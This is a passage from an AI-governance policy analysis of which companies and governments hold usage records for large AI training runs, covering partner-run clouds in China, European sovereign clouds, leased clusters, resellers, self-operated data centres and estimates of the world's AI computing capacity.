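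The Senate does not appear to have passed the bill. The November rule is consistent with that, since it regulates the supply of chips to a data centre and changes in their use rather than remote access directly. Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing but does not entirely reverse it.

The act would give Commerce firmer authority to write a rule requiring providers to keep or report usage records, and a stronger basis for subpoenas, because the rental could be the regulated transaction. It would not by itself impose those requirements. If the Senate does not pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

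## Sites and arrangements that the records miss

Subpoenas and reporting duties help only if a cloud company has useful records to hand over. That depends on who operates the control plane, who bills the user, where the records are stored and which government can obtain them.

In an ordinary foreign region, such as an AWS data centre in Brazil, the hyperscaler runs the control plane and one of its own companies sends the bill. Billing data also seem to go to a shared system. AWS keeps its regions largely independent of one another, but *Design approach*, AWS's description of its separate European cloud, lists billing and account management as exceptions. This is better evidence of central billing than the price list mentioned earlier, though it does not show which country the system is in.

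The government with the most direct legal route to the records depends on the arrangement, as the last column of the table shows. In China, local companies run AWS and Azure technology. In France and Germany, the companies Bleu, Delos and S3NS offer Microsoft or Google technology under local control. Some developers have no cloud provider.

| Arrangement | Who operates the control plane | Who bills the user | Where the records are | Which government can reach them |
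|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary foreign region | Hyperscaler | Hyperscaler | At the site and in a shared billing system | Provider's home country and host country |
| AWS and Azure in China | Sinnet, NWCD or 21Vianet | The same local company | China | China |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | AWS's German companies | AWS's Luxembourg company, for EU customers | EU, though some internal metrics may leave | Germany and Luxembourg; US reach is open to dispute |
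| Bleu, Delos and S3NS | The local company | The local company | France or Germany | France or Germany |
| Disconnected installation | Customer, local partner or vendor's staff | Vendor, often for equipment and licences | On site | Host country |
| Whole-cluster lease | Provider or tenant | Provider, perhaps as a fixed sum | Contract with the provider; job logs often with the tenant | Home countries of both, and host country |
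| Reseller | Provider | Reseller | Machine-hours with the provider; user's name with the reseller | Provider's country for the hours, reseller's for the name |
| Joint campus | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Probably split among the partners | Host country and partners' home countries |
| Self-operated facility | Developer | Nobody | With the developer | Developer's home country and host country |
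| Hyperscaler's own training | Hyperscaler | Nobody | In its internal allocation system | Hyperscaler's home country and host country |

### Partner-operated regions in China

Microsoft describes Azure in China as a physically separate cloud that 21Vianet, a Shanghai company, operates and sells independently. The company licenses the technology from Microsoft, according to the agreement 21Vianet offers sellers on its online marketplace.

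AWS has handed over much the same functions in China. AWSInsider (2017) reported that Sinnet took over the Beijing region and its existing customers in August 2016. Sinnet would sign the contracts, issue the bills and collect the money, while AWS supplied technology, guidance and expertise. Ningxia Western Cloud Data Technology (NWCD) runs AWS's other Chinese region.

A developer cannot use its ordinary AWS account in either AWS China region. AWS China's *Amazon Web Services FAQs* state that a company needs separate credentials and a Chinese business licence, and must pay in yuan. AWS confirms that these regions have their own account and billing systems, so if a company rented accelerators in both Singapore and Beijing, AWS's global ledger would show only the Singapore machines.

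The two Chinese operators, NWCD and Sinnet, can connect a customer's accounts more easily. NWCD's *Western Cloud Data Customer Agreement for Amazon Web Services (Ningxia Region)* lets a customer use one account in both operators' regions, and Sinnet's agreement gives NWCD access to the customer's account information. Sinnet can also disclose the customer's content when Chinese law or a Chinese authority requires it.

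A US investigator could ask AWS for any usage data it receives from Sinnet, such as totals for calculating a fee. But Sinnet is a separate company, so AWS probably has no right to demand the rest of Sinnet's usage data.

This gap may matter less than it seems for very large training runs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, is not aware of US hyperscalers installing even the weaker chips Nvidia makes for China in mainland Chinese data centres. Export licences and chip makers' sales records would be the best outside evidence of a change.

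### European sovereign clouds

A sovereign cloud is designed to keep data and operations under local control. AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026, as part of a €7.8 billion investment, according to InfoQ (2026). This cloud has its own billing, account and identity systems, so a training run on it should not appear in AWS's ordinary ledger in the United States.

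AWS promises to keep customers' content in the EU, along with the labels, permissions and configurations they create. But its design document allows operational data, "such as internal system metrics", to leave the EU for capacity planning, performance monitoring and security. Engineers in the United States might therefore be able to see that a German cluster was busy without having the bill that identifies the customer. The document does not specify whether the metrics cover individual machines.

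Revenue is another source of evidence. According to AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, customers in the EU contract with AWS's existing Luxembourg company. Amazon has to include that company's revenue in its group accounts, so its head office could notice a sudden increase in sales even if it had no hourly record of the machines.

Techzine points out that Amazon is still the ultimate owner of the German companies. A US court applying the test of control over records might decide that Amazon could order those companies to produce the billing data. AWS has tried to make this difficult by letting only staff in the EU access restricted data, involving those staff in reviews of law-enforcement requests, and committing to challenge any request that conflicts with EU law.

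Since 2020, when it began publishing the figure, AWS has reported giving the US government none of the content that its business and government customers store outside the United States. The figure does not show how often AWS handed over account details or usage records.

Bleu, Delos and S3NS are further from US control. Bleu belongs to the French companies Orange and Capgemini, and Delos to the German software company SAP. Both offer Microsoft's cloud services. S3NS, which the French company Thales controls, uses Google Cloud technology. As suppliers, Microsoft and Google may receive fault reports or licence totals, but a demand addressed to them would probably not produce the detailed records. French or German authorities could request those directly from the local company.

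All three mainly serve public bodies and companies with strict security requirements, so a very large training run would be unusual. The chip makers' sales records could show whether any of the three had bought enough accelerators for such a run.

### Disconnected installations

Google sells a version of its cloud that customers can run in their own buildings with no connection to Google or the internet. The control plane and its logs are on site. Google would know what equipment or software it had supplied and what the customer had paid, but it would receive usage data only if somebody exported them.

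Hardware in a customer's building may still be connected to the cloud provider. AWS Outposts are racks that AWS manages in the customer's data centre and connects to an AWS region. AWS also builds Dedicated Local Zones for single customers, either on the customer's premises or on AWS's. These have "pay-as-you-grow pricing", which suggests that AWS keeps some record of their size or use. An investigator therefore needs to know whether the machines send data to the provider, as well as who owns the building.

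A large training run doesn't need the internet once the data and software are on site, so it could technically take place on a disconnected cluster. Delivery records would still show how many accelerators arrived, and electricity use would roughly indicate whether they were busy.

### Whole clusters leased to one tenant

A tenant that leases an entire cluster pays for all the machines whether they are busy or not, so the provider has less reason to meter each one. The tenant may also hold the job logs and, under bare-metal rental, much of the telemetry.

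Project Rainier, Amazon's campus in Indiana, shows how large such arrangements can be. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that the campus had about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, with the computing capacity of 470,000 H100s. Epoch presumes that Anthropic is the only or main user, because of widespread reports that Amazon built the campus for Anthropic. A campus outside the United States could have the same kind of contract, and so might the capacity that Chinese developers reportedly lease in South-East Asia.

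At 16-bit precision, the Indiana chips could perform at most about 1.2 × 10^27 operations in a month, 120 times the EU's threshold of 10^25. At 35 per cent utilisation, they would pass that threshold in about 17 hours. The contract would therefore prove that the tenant could train a reportable model, but the job log would be better evidence of whether it did.

Investigators can use a site's power supply to estimate its computing capacity without the provider's records, provided they know which chips are on site. According to Epoch, figures disclosed by CoreWeave, a large American cloud company that specialises in AI chips, imply about 1,470 watts of computing equipment per H100. At that rate, 100 megawatts could run about 68,000 H100s. It could instead run about 48,000 newer Blackwell chips, which have the computing capacity of some 120,000 H100s.

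### Resellers and longer chains

When computing is sold through a reseller, the provider's records usually still include all the machine-hours but don't identify the user. This may have happened when Shenzhen University bought AWS computing through Yunda Technology.

The reseller checks in the 2024 US proposal are not in force, but contracts can close some of this gap. A customer that buys Azure in China through a partner signs one agreement with the partner and another with 21Vianet, so 21Vianet should know who the customer is. The Sinnet agreement forbids customers to resell the service. Such a ban gives the operator a reason to close an account, but it does not reveal an undisclosed user.

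A hyperscaler can also be the middleman. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Microsoft rents some computing from neoclouds (smaller cloud companies focused on AI) and rents it out to its own customers. The neocloud may then have the best hardware telemetry but only an invoice to Microsoft, while Microsoft has the customer's name. An investigator would need records from both companies and a way to match the machines across them.

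Bank transfers from the user to the reseller are the most useful outside evidence. Public tenders can also help when the user is a state body.

### Jointly built campuses

At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, the building, the chips and the models may belong to different companies. Epoch reports that Crusoe and Blue Owl own or co-own the site, while Oracle reportedly buys all the computing hardware. OpenAI uses the machines but has no known ownership stake in the site. An investigator would start with Oracle rather than the site's owners, because Oracle is the cloud provider.

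American companies have planned similar partnerships in the Gulf. In May 2025, the Emirati company G42 and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi that G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. The Saudi state-owned company Humain announced separate projects with AWS and xAI the same year.

The word "operate" can cover different jobs. If Oracle runs the control plane in Abu Dhabi, it could have much the same records as for an ordinary region. If OpenAI manages whole machines itself, Oracle may know only how many it supplied. The campus owner would have the electricity bills in either case, but might not know which customer used which rack. An investigator would need the operating contracts to find out which arrangement applies.

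Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule restored earlier chip-licensing requirements for several groups of countries, including the group with the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Even if BIS does not make usage reports a condition of those licences, the licence files would give the United States the advantage of an outside source for the number and type of chips.

### Self-operated facilities

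xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, owns and operates two large data centres around Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Epoch estimates that they had the capacity of about 550,000 H100s at the end of 2025. When xAI trains its own models there, no outside company bills it for the machines. It still needs scheduling records to share them among its staff, but it writes and keeps those records itself.

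A developer can switch between machines it runs itself and machines it rents. xAI trained Grok 2 on chips that Oracle owned. More recently, SpaceX has started renting some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). SpaceX should now have billing records for those customers but not for its own work, even if both run in the same building.

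Epoch used the capacity of xAI's data centres to estimate how much computing hardware the company owned. A foreign government could make a similar estimate from power contracts and building permits, although this would only give an upper limit on how much training was possible.

Chip sales are less reliable evidence when buyers hide where the chips go. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100s into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. The official stock of Nvidia chips there was equivalent to about 400,000 H100s. Most of the smuggled chips appear to have passed through server assemblers or smaller Asian cloud companies, so no hyperscaler would have a record of their use.

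### Hyperscalers that train their own models

Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips. If it did so in a foreign data centre, there would be no customer account or invoice. Google would presumably still have good internal records, because its research teams, cloud business and other products compete for the same accelerators. But no customer would have a copy of those records or a reason to challenge them.

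Outside estimates are very rough. Epoch's median estimate is that Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, used the equivalent of 1.6 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1 million to 2.5 million. The range is wide mainly because Google does not disclose how it divides its machines. Meta, which has no cloud division, is also hard to estimate. Its recommendation systems use a large share of its chips, and Epoch estimated that its AI laboratory used between 33 and 81 per cent of Meta's own working machines.

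A cloud provider's records of its own training runs may, in one respect, be easier to obtain than its records of a customer's. The Stored Communications Act protects customer records, and an internal training run has no customer, so US officials with a legitimate investigation could probably get records of accelerator-hours with an ordinary subpoena.

Heim and colleagues would treat a company that supplies its own computing as a compute provider, so that it could not avoid the rules by classifying a training run as internal. The company would have to report its use, but someone else would have to check the figures. Chip purchases and electricity use would again put an upper limit on how much computing it could have done.

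### Runs divided among accounts or providers

Suppose a developer uses 1.8 × 10^25 operations to train one model, split equally among three providers. Each provider hosts only 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU figure. If the job ran at 35 per cent utilisation, the machines on each bill could have performed at most about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, so no provider could rule out a reportable run. But each provider's best estimate would still be too low, and none could calculate the total.

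Using several providers is normal and does not suggest that a developer is hiding anything. Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon and Google in 2025, and added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026. Epoch estimates that Anthropic used the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025. Two Amazon campuses probably supplied between 500,000 and 700,000 of these, so Amazon's records for those campuses would have covered only about 40 to 60 per cent of the total.

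If the developer divides a run among several accounts at one provider, the provider can add them together once it knows that they have the same owner. Matching customers across providers would be much harder. It would require:

- A common identifier for each customer's ultimate owner. Finance already has one in the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character company code whose records can also name a parent company, but cloud customers do not generally need one.
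- One definition of ownership. A developer with four equal shareholders could have four owners under the 2024 US proposal's 25 per cent test, but no ultimate parent under the November 2026 rule.
- Comparable usage data, with the type of chip, the number of accelerator-hours and the dates of use.
- A body with the legal power to receive the data. Competing providers would be reluctant to show one another their customer lists, and doing so could breach contracts or competition law.

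The November rule covers only part of this, because it adds up capacity only across linked data centres and would not normally combine a customer's machines at separate companies.

Even perfect matching would give only the total for a group of companies, which might be training several models. To tell whether the sites were training the same model, an investigator would also have to compare dates and look for repeated exchanges of updates between them. If the developer instead finishes one stage of training at the first provider and continues at the second, it may need to transfer the model only once, and ordinary traffic could easily hide that transfer.

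The developer's own accounts are useful here because they should include its payments to every provider. Epoch tested this approach on OpenAI. It estimated OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 as 1.64 million H100s based on that year's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion, and as 1.74 million based on the electrical power OpenAI disclosed. For the end of 2024, the spending estimate was about a third higher than the power estimate.

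Power capacity and cloud spending agreed less well for Anthropic. A leaked OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year might explain the difference. Spending therefore seems accurate enough to show that one provider has only a small part of the total, but too imprecise to decide a case near a legal threshold.

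### The share of AI computing that hyperscalers own

Epoch AI's latest estimate is that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The estimate comes mostly from chip makers' revenue, analysts' reports and company statements. To measure capacity, Epoch converts each chip to an equivalent number of H100s based on the chip's peak 8-bit speed.

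Central billing records cover much less than 71 per cent, because hyperscalers use many of their chips themselves. Google alone owned about 25 per cent of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and only about half of its AI computing went to its cloud business in 2025. Some of that half ran Google's own Gemini models for business customers, whose bills are not for renting accelerators to train a model.

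| What to count | Approximate share of world AI computing |
|---|---|
| Everything the five hyperscalers own | 71 per cent |
| Without Meta, which has no cloud division | 61 per cent |
| Also without the half of Google's computing outside its cloud business | 49 per cent |
| Also without DeepMind's estimated share of Google's cloud computing | 44 per cent |

The last figure is still too high. It includes the chips that Microsoft and Amazon use for their own models and products, which Epoch does not count separately. It also includes any chips in AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, which has a separate billing system. The figure omits some machines that hyperscalers rent from neoclouds and bill to customers, but this error is smaller.

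Epoch's ownership data do not show where the chips are. If half of the remaining 44 per cent were outside the United States, roughly in line with data-centre capacity in general, central billing records would cover foreign sites with at most about 22 per cent of the world's AI computing. The true share is probably lower, since several of the largest known AI campuses are in the United States.

Many chips were also not yet working. By Epoch's median estimates, about 69 per cent of Google's AI capacity and 74 per cent of Meta's were in operation at the end of 2025. Installation delays affect other owners too, so they may not change the hyperscalers' share much. But they would make estimates of a particular site's computing too high if those estimates were based on chip sales.

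For very large training runs, the leading developers matter more than the average chip owner. Epoch's estimates for five of them add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or roughly 30 per cent of the world total:

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Outside cloud providers |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Parent company |
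| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Outside cloud providers |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Parent company |
| SpaceX's AI business | 0.62 million | Its own data centres |

OpenAI and Anthropic account for 48 per cent of this total, so outside providers should have billed for about half of the leading developers' computing. For nearly all the rest, the developer or its parent company held the only usage records.

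These shares may already be out of date. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the chips in the end-2025 figures would now be only about a third of the world's total. Some developers have also begun to buy their own chips. Anthropic ordered $21 billion worth of Google's TPUs in late 2025 and early 2026, and Epoch expected deliveries during 2026. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* in October that OpenAI planned to buy TPUs too. If the developers run these chips themselves, Google will have a record of the sale but no billing record of the hours the chips are used.
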